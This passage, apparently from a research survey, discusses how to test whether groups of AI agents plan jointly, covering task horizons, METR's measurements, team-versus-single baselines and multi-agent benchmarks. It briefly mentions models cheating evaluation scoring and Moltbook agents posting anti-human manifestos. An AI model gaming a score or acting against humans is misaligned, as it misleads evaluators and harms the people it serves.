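The second premise fails here too. A footpath shortens the walk for everyone who uses it, even if no one set out to make one. Limiting the premise to long sequences of steps that pay off only at the end does not save it, although such sequences seem unlikely to arise by accident. A solitary wasp of the genus *Paralastor* builds a mud funnel over its nest in five stages, and each finished stage is the stimulus for the next. Natural selection can produce such a sequence without any foresight in the wasp. Training might likewise give AI agents routines that serve a goal they do not represent. An observer who chooses the goal after seeing the outcome can also nearly always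 find one that fits.

### When the usual means fail

A better test is to change the group's situation and see whether its behaviour adapts. Suppose a group normally reaches goal $g$ by means $m$. An experimenter can block $m$ while leaving open another means that the agents could find, or can replace $g$ with a goal that $m$ does not serve. If the agents are acting on a plan for $g$, they should look for the other means in the first case and drop $m$ in the second. Agents following a routine that merely happened to achieve $g$ are more likely to carry on, stop or start again.

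The wasp fails this test. In 1978 a researcher named Smith made a round hole in the neck of a funnel just after the third stage. The wasp inspected the damage several times and then built a second funnel over the hole. The hole provided the same stimulus as the entrance to a new nest.

Passing is harder to interpret, because groups without a joint plan can also adapt to disruption. If a farmer fences off a footpath, walkers will soon wear a new one around the fence, though each is only replanning their own route. As with repair after failure, adaptation is good evidence of a joint plan only if the obstacle is new and an agent's response goes beyond its own task. For example, if the experimenter blocks one agent's step, a partner might abandon a step of its own that was useful only in combination with the blocked one.

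A group that has a plan can also fail the test. The agents may not notice the obstacle or may fail to think of an alternative, and workers may wait for an orchestrator that the experimenter left out of the test. Traffic lights on a fixed timer keep changing when the road is closed, although engineers planned them. Failure therefore suggests that nothing in the tested system is planning now, but it is little evidence of who originally planned the behaviour.

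### A convention in a population of language models

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, show that agents can coordinate without aiming at the collective result. In their experiment, which *Science Advances* published in 2025, 24 copies of one model played a naming game. At each step, the program paired two copies at random, and each picked a letter from the same ten, listed in shuffled order. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy had a record of its last five encounters. It was instructed in its prompt to maximise its own points and was not told that it belonged to a population.

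The population settled on a single letter with all four models tested. Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so by about round 15, and the older Llama 2 took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached consensus, as did populations choosing from 26 letters.

Shared training explains some of this agreement without any interaction, since most copies given the whole alphabet chose A before they had played. The ten-letter list, which left out A, is better evidence that interaction has an effect. Single copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 showed no significant preference among those letters, but their populations settled on some letters more often than others.

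In a simpler game with only Q and M, Ashery and colleagues saw how such a bias develops. Copies of Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time in their first encounter, statistically indistinguishable from chance. They almost always repeated their letter after a match (99.4%) and switched after a mismatch (97.3%). But by the third encounter, copies with mixed records favoured M, and its overall share had risen to 56.3%. Later encounters reinforced this lead. Testing the copies one at a time, with empty records, would not have revealed the bias.

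The result is not a convention in Lewis's strict sense, because the copies had no information about a population and so could have no common knowledge about it. It looks more like a convention if Burge and the critics of common knowledge are right. Each copy tried to match its partner, and none tried to get the whole population to use one letter. The researchers expected a consensus but did not ask the copies for one.

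They also added agents that always used the other letter, to see how many it would take to overturn an established convention. The number needed ranged from 67% of the population for Llama 2 to 2% for Llama 3, which is one agent in a population of 48. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker letter without any such agents. Dropping a letter when it stops working is not enough to pass the counterfactual test, because each copy was responding only to its own recent encounters, and none had to change its letter for the sake of pairs it was not in. The experiment is good evidence that unplanned conventions are possible, but the models are now old and the choices were only letters, so it is weak evidence about how often agents form them when doing real work.

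### People behind the agents

Experimenters know who wrote an agent's instructions in a laboratory, but usually not on the open internet. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Within days its agents appeared to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism, issued manifestos against humanity and begun to invent a secret language. Li (2026) argues in *The Moltbook Illusion* that people were responsible for most of this. Researchers at the security company Wiz had already found that about 17,000 human accounts operated the 1.5 million agents the site claimed, and 404 Media had reported that people could post as any agent.

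Li used the timing of posts to judge whether Moltbook accounts were autonomous or human-influenced. The software behind the agents woke them on a regular schedule, at least four hours apart, and Li reasoned that a person who prompts an agent by hand will disturb the rhythm. For each of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the mean gap. Li classed accounts with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous and those with a ratio above 1 as human-influenced. By this measure, 15.3% of the accounts were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced, and the rest were unclear.

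Li then looked for the first post in each of six viral phenomena, and none came from a clearly autonomous account. Crustafarianism, the claims of consciousness and the promotion of cryptocurrency all began with irregular accounts. Agents' references to "my human" came from the platform's instructions. The manifestos began with an account in the unclear range, but Li attributes them to people because they became one-seventh as common after an outage. The origin of the secret language remained uncertain.

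The most striking case of apparent teamwork involved four accounts that wrote 32% of the comments Li analysed, nearly all on one day. When more than one of them commented on the same post, the typical gap between comments was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person was running a script. However, the four accounts' comments were more varied than those of other accounts, which Li concedes is evidence against a single operator.

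It is unclear how reliably timing shows whether an agent is autonomous or human-operated. Li had no posts whose true origin was known, and timing did not correlate with post content or owner characteristics. The main check is the outage, after which operators had to log their agents in again. Of the authors who posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, and Li takes this to mean that human-operated agents came back first. But Li also reports that the autonomous share jumped to 47.9% in the days after the restart, and contradicts the first explanation by claiming that this happened because scheduled agents came back before human operators did.

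A regular schedule also does not show who thought of the content. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the files in which Moltbook's operators set their agents' beliefs, personalities and posting rules. An operator could write a religion into such a file and leave the agent to preach it every four hours. Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues argue in *Behind the Prompt* (2026) that a private instruction could have produced any post an agent makes, so public data cannot show whether a particular post was autonomous. They allow a partial exception when an agent reacts to news faster than a person could write and send an instruction. In that case the agent probably acted on its own, though a slow reaction is no evidence either way. Their argument is more convincing than Li's, and Li's percentages are best read as rough estimates of how many people were prompting by hand.

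Li's broader suspicion has better support, because other studies found little coordination to explain. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that Moltbook's agents interacted a great deal but hardly influenced one another. *Governance by Design* (2026) cites a success rate of 6.7% on cooperative tasks on Moltbook. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) cites other researchers who reported token economies and the beginnings of government there. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as coordination, since agents can post a constitution that none of them follows.

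Before crediting agents with a joint plan, an evaluator has to rule out that the plan came from a person, and the agents' public behaviour is seldom enough to do so. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) explains that the affected site sees what an agent did, while other parties hold the evidence of who was running it. It reports that the source of the Hugging Face attack became clear only when two companies' investigations connected. The evaluator needs the agents' configuration files, their prompts and a log of every human intervention during the run. Cutting off the operators and watching whether the coordination continues would also help, but it cannot exclude a plan that somebody wrote into the configuration beforehand.

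## What a long horizon is, for one agent and for a group

An evaluator can show that a group's plan is its own and not a person's without showing whether it reaches five minutes ahead or five days. Developers describe agents, tasks and plans as "long-horizon", and the term can refer to at least four different lengths.

The task horizon is the length of a task, usually given as the time a skilled person needs for it. Lookahead is how many steps ahead an agent's present choice depends on expected consequences. The commitment span is how long an agent or group keeps to a plan while circumstances change. The coupling gap is the time between two agents' actions when one depends on the other. Any one of them can be long while the rest are short:

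- An agent repairs a large program by fixing whichever test fails next, and a second agent checks each fix at once. A person would need a week, so the task horizon is long. But neither agent thinks beyond the current error, and the first drops its approach whenever a new error appears.
- A chess program gives up its queen to force checkmate twelve moves later, which takes long lookahead. A strong player could solve the position in ten minutes, and the program has no partner and calculates everything afresh after each reply.
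- An agent has to keep a website's layout unchanged for a month and refuses every request to alter it. Its commitment span is long, but each refusal takes seconds, requires no thought about the future and reaches the agent that asked immediately.
- One agent saves some test data in January because its instructions say to save all such files, and another agent uses the data in March. The coupling gap is two months. Each agent did a minute's work, and the first had no expectation that anyone would need the file.

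Tessera and colleagues write the coupling gap as $\Delta t = |t - t'|$, where $t$ and $t'$ are the times of the two dependent actions. In their game ALEM, the gap is large for long-range dependencies, small for handovers that a second agent must complete within a short window, and zero for joint actions in the same step. A shorter gap can be harder to manage, because agents that must act in the same step have to agree on when to act, while a file can stay on a disk until an agent needs it. ALEM's hard setting shortens the handover windows and more often requires every agent to act at once.

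These differences help explain some odd failures. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who gave agents six days, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and the central questions of two unpublished research papers. The agents completed the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the research, and the original researchers scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6. Kirgis and colleagues blame instruction drift and ineffective backtracking, among other things. An agent can run for six days and still have too short a commitment span, if it drifts from its instructions, or in effect too long a one, if it fails to back out of a dead end.

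### How METR measures the task horizon

The best-known measure comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the calculation now goes roughly like this:

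1. Skilled professionals attempt each task as quickly as they can, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.
2. METR gives the model tools and runs it six times on each task. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated the scoring.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the chance of success against the logarithm of human time.
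4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

If $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls, the chance of success on a task of length $t$ is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

The paper's first version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that 80% horizons were about five times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.86. On that curve, a model with a two-hour 50% horizon has an 80% chance of completing a 24-minute task and a 20% chance of completing a ten-hour one.

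The 50% horizon was about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, about 110 minutes for o3, and two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5 that August. The original paper estimated a doubling time of about seven months. As of September 2026, the newest entry in METR's list was Claude Mythos Preview, added in May. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives its 80% horizon as four hours. When METR added the model, it warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Naam cites an estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the best models now available, but that is projected from a different index. The full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also includes the claim that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

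A 16-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, measured by how long it takes a person, and not how long a model can work unattended. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. The people METR times are new to the task, like a freshly hired contractor, and would be slower than someone who knew the code. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with clear goals and automatic scoring. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

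The human times are a weak point, especially for long tasks. In its January update, METR (2026) had measured times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in its suite. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the results with the uncertainty in those times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the times as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR also leaves out people's failed attempts, and counting them raised the horizons by 28–47%.

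The same proportional increase in time horizon can be much harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

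Horizons are far shorter on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded unaided at 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. A logistic curve through the two October figures crosses 50% at a little over two hours and 80% at about 15 minutes. Naam estimates 80% horizons of 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and 9 minutes for Google. He calculates that METR-style projections for current models are 33 to 41 times too long.

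Some of that gap depends on whose work METR times. An expert in the relevant field may be up to ten times faster than METR's professionals, so the same job counts as a shorter task inside a company. Even a tenfold difference doesn't explain the whole gap, and vague goals probably explain much of the rest. METR has no reliable measurements in this range, so Naam is comparing companies' figures with a projection, and his exact multiples are doubtful. But his warning against treating benchmark horizons as hours of office work is sound.

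### Discounting and compounding error

Reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward, has a horizon of its own. Researchers often multiply a reward that is $k$ steps away by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly less than 1. Over an endless run the weights add up to

$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma},$$

which is 100 if $\gamma$ is 0.99. People therefore speak of an effective horizon of about 100 steps. This isn't a cut-off, because a reward 100 steps away still has 37% of its full weight and one 500 steps away has 0.7%. The discount factor determines how much distant rewards count in training. An agent trained with a high one may still be unable to work out how to reach them.

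Almost the same arithmetic describes reliability. If an agent gets each step right with probability 0.99, its errors are independent and a single one ruins the job, its chance of completing 100 steps is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

The chance falls to one half after 69 steps. For an 80% chance, the job can be no longer than 22 steps.

In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord argued that METR's results roughly fit a constant failure rate of this kind. But a constant rate would make the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% horizon, and METR's first paper found it was about a fifth. Differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length can explain the discrepancy. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.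 When easy and hard tasks are mixed, the average success rate falls more gradually as tasks get longer than it would with a single failure rate.

Agents can also correct mistakes. If an agent gets one step in a hundred wrong but catches and repairs nine in ten of its errors, only one step in a thousand is left with an error, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. This only works if the agent can recognise its errors. It can see when a program fails a test, but a badly chosen research question produces no error message, which may be why the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied could finish the engineering but not the research.

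### Testing lookahead

A long task requires no lookahead if the next step is always obvious, so the task horizon doesn't measure lookahead. A more direct test is to change a distant payoff, keep everything nearer the same, and see whether the agent's first move changes. If the move changes and the agent had no other cue, its first choice depended on an outcome that far away.

Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues included tests of this kind in *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (2023). In one story, a lobby opens onto two rooms. Each leads through another room to a chest, one holding $10 and the other $50, and the model has to choose which room to enter first. A story can then change what is at the end of a route, so that a model that plans should make a different first choice. The eight models tested, all now obsolete, coped with some simple layouts,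 but in others they invented routes or went in loops.

More recent work uses far longer delays. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models run a simulated company for a year. An agent sees only its last 20 turns and a scratchpad. Every job it completes for a client builds trust, which can cut the work on that client's later jobs by up to half, so an agent does better if it concentrates on one or two good clients early. The three most successful models did so, while most of the others spread their work and never earned much of a reduction. Agents kept a list of clients to work with in only 6 of the 30 runs whose scratchpads the researchers analysed.

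A difference in lookahead seems to explain this, but an agent might also return to a client out of habit or because trusted clients' jobs pay more immediately. He and colleagues compare the models with a simple rule that always takes the best-paid job. This rule is a baseline for earnings without lookahead, but beating it doesn't prove that an agent is planning. Their simulation is deterministic, so a stronger test would be easy to run. An experimenter could repeat the same year without the later benefits of trust, tell the agent about the change, and see whether it still concentrated on a few clients in January.

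In a game, researchers can also estimate lookahead from ordinary play. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) studied people playing a version of four-in-a-row on a four-by-nine board. They built a program that searches through possible moves, judges positions by simple patterns such as three pieces in a line, and sometimes overlooks a pattern. They adjusted the program to predict each player's moves as well as possible, then measured how deeply it searched. The programs fitted to stronger players searched more deeply.

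The result depends on the program describing the player fairly well. Someone who judges positions very well at a glance can make the same moves as someone who calculates, so the fitting procedure may estimate a deep search for both. This is a serious problem for neural networks, because they can learn a great deal of this judgement in training.

Examining a network's internals can help show whether it plans ahead. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a network from the program Leela Chess Zero that picks a move without any explicit search. They chose puzzles that a weaker network got wrong. Altering the activations for the square involved in a later move harmed the network's choice of first move unusually badly. A probe could also identify the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions where the network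 found a single best line. The alterations are stronger evidence than the probe, because a network might contain information about a future move without using it. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended this work and found signs of look-ahead up to seven moves, though this varied greatly with the position.

Language models sometimes prepare words in a similar way. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, it already had "rabbit" active as a possible ending. When the researchers suppressed that word, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. This is convincing evidence of lookahead over one line of verse. But an agent that plans over several days has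 to keep its plan in notes, and we can't infer from this result how far ahead a written plan can extend.

### A group's horizon

A group can complete longer tasks than any of its members could alone if the agents hand work on. Each agent works until its context is full or its part is done, then leaves the result and some notes for the next agent to continue from. The group's commitment span can also outlast its members, since a new agent can take up a plan it did not help make.

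Whether the handovers succeed depends mostly on whether the work is checked. Suppose a job has ten stages that must follow one another, each as long as the members' 50% horizon. If one agent tries each stage and passes on its result unchecked, the job succeeds with probability $0.5^{10}$, or about once in a thousand attempts. If a verifier can recognise a failed stage, and up to five agents try each stage, a stage succeeds about 97% of the time and the job about 73% of the time.

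That calculation assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. GPT-5's results suggest otherwise, because it failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon. If each stage has a one-in-three chance of being one that GPT-5 always fails, the chance that a ten-stage job contains no such stage is $(2/3)^{10}$, or less than 2%. More copies of GPT-5 would not help with a job that contains one. The group would need a member with different abilities, or an orchestrator that could break that stage into smaller ones that GPT-5 can complete.

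A group's size therefore shows little about its horizon. Three quantities that are nearly the same for one agent come apart for a group: the total work, the longest chain of steps that depend on one another, and the elapsed time. Suppose several agents are writing a manual. Each of its twenty chapters takes an hour, and one agent then needs two hours to edit the whole. The total work is 22 hours, and the longest dependent chain is three hours, one for a chapter and two for the editing. Five agents finish in six hours, because each writes four chapters before the editing starts. Twenty agents finish in three, and a hundred agents cannot finish any sooner. In general, if $W$ is the total work, $C$ the longest chain and $N$ the number of equally fast agents, the elapsed time is

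$$T_N \geq \max\left(C, \frac{W}{N}\right).$$

METR makes the same distinction when it defines a task. It counts solving a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

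Google's 93 subagents spent 12 hours on an operating system. On this view, they could have done up to about 1,100 agent-hours of work, but no chain of steps could have taken them longer than 12 hours. Similarly, OpenAI's 10,000 agents spent a few days on the Navier–Stokes problem, so their longest chain could have taken no more than those few days. Adding agents does not raise this limit, though a person might take much longer to complete the same chain because agents often work faster than people.

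Splitting a chain of dependent steps among agents can even make a group perform worse than one agent working alone. The Decoder's *More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds* describes 180 experiments that gave single agents and several kinds of team the same prompts, tools and token budgets. On financial analysis, which divides into independent parts, a team with a central coordinator did 81% better than a single agent. On planning tasks in Minecraft, where every item an agent makes changes what it can make next, every kind of team did worse, by 39% to 70%. Compared with a single agent, errors grew up to 17 times as fast when agents did not share information and about 4 times as fast under a coordinator. OpenAI's recent training of agents to work together may have reduced these losses, but information in one agent's context still has to reach another through messages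 or files.

### What a hundred agents buy

Economists measure how well work divides among workers with a parameter $\lambda$, defined so that $N$ workers finish a job $N^\lambda$ times as fast as one. It is 1 if the workers never get in each other's way and 0 if extra workers make no difference. The total labour is then $N \times N^{-\lambda} = N^{1-\lambda}$ times what one worker would need. Understanding AI reports that Ord has applied this formula to groups of AI agents and estimates a $\lambda$ of 0.5 to 0.7 for groups running GPT-5.6 Sol, in line with economists' estimates for human teams.

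For 100 agents the two ends of that range give

$$100^{0.5} = 10 \quad\text{and}\quad 100^{0.7} \approx 25,$$

so they finish 10 to 25 times sooner. They use $100^{0.5} = 10$ times the labour in the first case and $100^{0.3} \approx 4$ times in the second. A job that one agent could do in 100 hours would take the group between 4 and 10 hours, and the developer would pay for between 400 and 1,000 agent-hours.

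Ord's figure is an average over kinds of work, and no single $\lambda$ can hold at every group size. The manual with twenty chapters divides almost perfectly at first, with a $\lambda$ close to 1, but once every chapter has its own agent, adding more doesn't help. The formula also applies only to jobs that one agent could eventually finish. It relates extra labor to time saved, so it can't show whether a group could solve a problem that a single agent never would.

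In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, the gain from adding agents was mostly in speed. The system card, as Understanding AI describes it, compares groups of up to 100 agents with a single agent. The largest improvement came between one agent and ten, and further agents added much less. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had longer. Similarly, Ord's range implies that 10 agents should need three to five times as long as 100, so they should match two hours' work by the larger group after six to ten hours.

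In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam generalises from results of this kind. He argues that adding agents helps with speed, but that the benefit on harder problems shrinks very quickly and may disappear. He admits that there is less experimental data than he would like, and his projection to a billion agents goes far beyond any group anyone has tested.

The main evidence that teams can outperform single agents is a paper released by Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley on 17 September 2026, which compared several arrangements of collaborating agents with single agents. On some benchmarks the teams scored higher even when the single agent had plenty of time and resources, and only a team finished one of the tasks. Teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress along the way. This fits the arithmetic of handovers, in which nearly all the benefit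 comes from catching failures early. According to Understanding AI, it is unclear whether the result extends beyond a few examples. Anthropic's results are also a good reason for caution.

### Baselines for a claim of team advantage

The meaning of "the team did better" depends on what the team was compared with. If a single agent gets the same elapsed time as a group of 100, the group may use a hundred times as much computing. A win then shows that the group is faster, which may be all a company with a deadline wants to know, but not that the group is a good use of money.

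A fair comparison between a single agent and a team gives the single agent as many tokens as the whole team. Researchers at Google and MIT found that, for the same number of tokens, single agents completed about three times as many tasks as centrally coordinated teams. The single agent should also have the same notes, checks and restarts as the team, because a model whose context has filled up may do nothing useful with another ten hours. Otherwise, evaluators may mistake the benefit of a fresh context for a benefit of teamwork.

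Evaluators tend to overlook the need to compare a team with independent attempts. Suppose a single agent solves a problem 1% of the time. If 100 copies try it separately, and their successes are independent, at least one of them succeeds with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

A team of 100 that solves the problem 60% of the time has then gained nothing from working together, even though its success rate is sixty times that of one agent. The comparison is fair only if the evaluator picks out the successful attempt using the same checker the team had. This is easy for a formal proof, which software can check. There may be no reliable checker for an essay or a business plan, and a hundred drafts are worth little more than one unless someone can pick out a good one.

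The independent attempts are the most important comparison when looking for evidence of joint planning, because they keep the number of agents and the total compute the same and remove only the interaction. A team that beats them has benefited from its messages, shared files or division of labour. The gain may still come from an orchestrator's plan, or from agents reacting to one another without a plan, rather than from joint planning.

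The public evidence on the Navier–Stokes work includes none of these comparisons. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Noam Brown of OpenAI said he had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents. He said a thousand might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI had not tried it because runs of that size are so expensive. He mainly credited the underlying model and said he wouldn't give even 10% of the credit to the use of many agents. Brown works on multi-agent systems, so he had little reason to play them down. But without a run of 10,000 separate attempts for comparison, his 10% is a guess, and so is any larger share that others attribute to the group.

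## Benchmarks that set teams of agents long tasks

Evaluators can more easily tell whether agents gain from working together when the task requires cooperation, either because two agents must act at once or because each has only part of what the job needs. Two benchmarks from 2026 build long runs out of such tasks. ALEM, the survival game by Tessera and colleagues, gives three agents up to 10,000 steps. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts teams of up to 20 agents in an online role-playing game for up to 55 rounds. Both measure what a team achieves, so an evaluator has to infer from the results whether the team had a joint plan.

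### How ALEM makes agents cooperate

In ALEM, a forager, a miner and a warrior gather wood and ore, craft tools, fight monsters and descend through nine levels. Most of the rules come from an earlier game, Craftax. Tessera and colleagues added tasks for more than one agent, which the game places at random among the trees, ores, monsters and building sites of each new world. There are three kinds:

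- In a handover, one agent starts a job and another must finish it within a few steps.
- In a hard synchronous task, two or three agents must act on the same target in the same step, or they get nothing.
- In a soft synchronous task, an agent can get a small reward alone, but agents who act together get a bonus.

These tasks cover the short coupling gaps, and the crafting recipes supply the long ones.

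A single parameter, $\alpha$, sets the difficulty and is 0.3 on Easy, 0.6 on Medium and 0.9 on Hard. An agent fails with probability $\alpha$ when it does a job outside its speciality or tries a soft task alone. Raising $\alpha$ also makes more tasks require all three agents and cuts the time limit for handovers from 9–17 steps on Easy to 3–6 on Hard. The map and the number of coordination tasks stay the same, so a lower score on Hard is due to harder coordination.

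Ordinary achievements, such as making a pickaxe, are worth up to 217 points, and coordinated ones up to 159. An achievement counts once, whichever agent unlocks it. On Hard, a team of three copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 13.8% of the base points and 17.5% of the coordination points, which gives a total of

$$\frac{0.138 \times 217 + 0.175 \times 159}{376} \approx 15.4\%.$$

To put such numbers in context, Tessera and colleagues provide three reference points. One is a set of small neural networks that learned the game by reward over a billion steps. Another is a scripted policy that sees the whole world and controls all three players. For the third, three of the researchers played the game themselves, once on Easy and once on Hard. These are the scores on Hard, in per cent:

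| Team | Base | Coordination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8 | 17.5 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8 | 4.2 | 8.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.3 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| Average of 13 language models | 5.6 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| Trained networks | 13.6 | 17.6 | 15.3 |
| Scripted policy | 7.3 | 17.0 | 11.4 |
| Three people | 24.4 | 18.9 | 22.1 |

The human score comes from a single session played by people who had designed the game. They stopped after 455 steps, so the score is not an upper limit.

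GPT-5.4's weakness at coordination is clearest on Hard, where its share of the coordination points was less than half that of the much smaller Gemma 4 26B. GPT-5.4's agents traded items more often than Gemini's did (48.9 trades per game against 29.3), but revived fallen teammates half as often.

The language models' average total was about 6% at all three difficulties, while the trained networks' average fell from 21.4% on Easy to 15.3% on Hard. Most of the language models coordinated so little on Easy that stricter conditions could hardly lower their totals.

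Construction is the part of ALEM that most resembles a long joint plan. A shelter takes ten wood and five stone. A forge also takes iron, which the team can mine only after making better tools. The agents must then meet at the site and build together, or hand the job over in time. Gemini earned 7% of the available construction reward, no other language model earned more than 2%, and the trained networks earned none.

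### Messages, notes and written plans

Tessera and colleagues removed parts of the agents' equipment to see what coordination depended on. Removing messages had the largest effect, lowering Gemini's coordination score on Hard from 17.5% to 5.3% and Gemma 4 31B's from 8.8% to 3.8%. Base scores changed much less, and Gemma's rose slightly, so the messages helped with joint work in particular.

Removing the scratchpad lowered Gemini's coordination score to 13.1% but left Gemma's almost unchanged at 8.6%. Limiting reasoning lowered both models' coordination scores, Gemini's to 9.7% at the lowest setting Google allows and Gemma's to 5.5% with reasoning switched off. It was also the only one of the three changes that lowered both models' base scores.

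The contents of the scratchpads may explain why only Gemini did worse without them. Gemini often wrote schedules. In one, a warrior planned to finish a handover at step 9, move west at step 10 and give wood to a teammate at step 11, because it expected the teammate to ask for some. Gemma mostly wrote down its position and surroundings, which the game would show it again.

To count plans, the researchers had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, label 7,167 messages, scratchpad entries and pieces of reasoning without telling it which model had written them. A text counted as containing an ordered plan if it set out at least two concrete actions beyond the current one. Ordered plans appeared in 68.7% of Gemini's scratchpad entries and 32.5% of Gemma's. Contingency plans, such as what to do if a teammate fails to arrive, appeared in 17.9% of Gemini's entries and 3.5% of Gemma's. Both models planned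 in most of their reasoning. When they did, Gemini's notes or messages at the same step also contained a plan 88.8% of the time, compared with 60.3% for Gemma.

These counts show that Gemini wrote plans, but not that it followed them. No human checked the labels systematically, and the labelling model belongs to the same family as Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers also did not check whether the plan in an agent's notes matched the one in its reasoning. Requiring only two future actions is also a lenient standard for a game that can last thousands of steps.

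The labels also suggest that agents seldom agreed on plans. Gemini assigned an action to a teammate in 41.1% of its messages, but only 3.5% of its scratchpad entries recorded something a teammate had agreed to do, and on Hard only 1.6% of its messages contained a question. The agents mostly announced what they would do or told others what to do. An agent that doesn't write down a teammate's promise will probably lose track of it after eight steps, and then it can't notice if the teammate breaks it.

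All six teams that mixed different models had lower coordination scores than their members averaged in teams of identical copies. The gap averaged 3.3 percentage points, although five of the six mixed teams earned more base points. Scores also varied with the roles the models took: a team of one Gemini and two Gemma models scored 5.0% with Gemini as the warrior and 8.6% with Gemini as the miner, compared with 11.9% for the teams of identical copies. Six teams are too few to explain why mixing models lowered coordination, but differences in how the models write messages and plan are a plausible cause.

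### AgentWorld's tasks

AgentWorld makes agents depend on each other by giving them different skills, possessions and starting places. One of its tasks is a larger version of the smithy, with ten agents. Miners dig ore and coal, a smelter makes iron bars, and smiths forge swords and an axe. Five people wrote 100 such tasks, and a language model produced 100 variants. Nearly half of the original tasks involve three agents.

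The agents take turns in each round, each using one of 13 tools. One call to the attack tool covers walking to a monster, fighting it and collecting the loot, so agents can focus on deciding who should do what. The setting is a black box, so an agent sees its own surroundings and the chat but not what the others observe, think or have done. Sending a chat message takes a turn, whereas an agent in ALEM can send one with every action. At the end, a program checks whether the team has met the goal.

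Gemini 3 Flash completed 52% of the original tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 45%, GPT-5 Mini 36% and DeepSeek R1-70B 20%. Gemini met 71.5% of the intermediate checkpoints, so its teams often got partway through a task and then stalled. GPT-5 Mini sent four times as many messages as Gemini but completed fewer tasks. In the tasks it failed, 26% of its actions were chat.

Shu and colleagues sorted 61 faulty messages from Gemini's teams by type. The largest group, 23 messages, was out of date or redundant, such as a request for sticks after the wizard had already made its staff. In ten, an agent mistook its own role or asked the wrong teammate for something. Nine contained factual errors, and in seven an agent declared the task finished too early. The rest were idle chatter, or contradicted either themselves or the situation. The outdated messages suggest that agents often had a poor idea of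 their partners' progress.

### The share of actions on a causal path

A team can complete a task while most of its members do nothing useful. To measure this, Shu and colleagues introduce Causal Collaboration Effectiveness (CCE), the share of a team's actions that lie on a causal path to success. They calculate it in three stages:

1. A language model, GPT-4.1, picks out the actions that directly completed the task.
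2. The model works backwards one round at a time and marks every action that helped an action already marked.
3. If $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of marked actions and $\mathcal{T}$ the set of all actions by all agents, then

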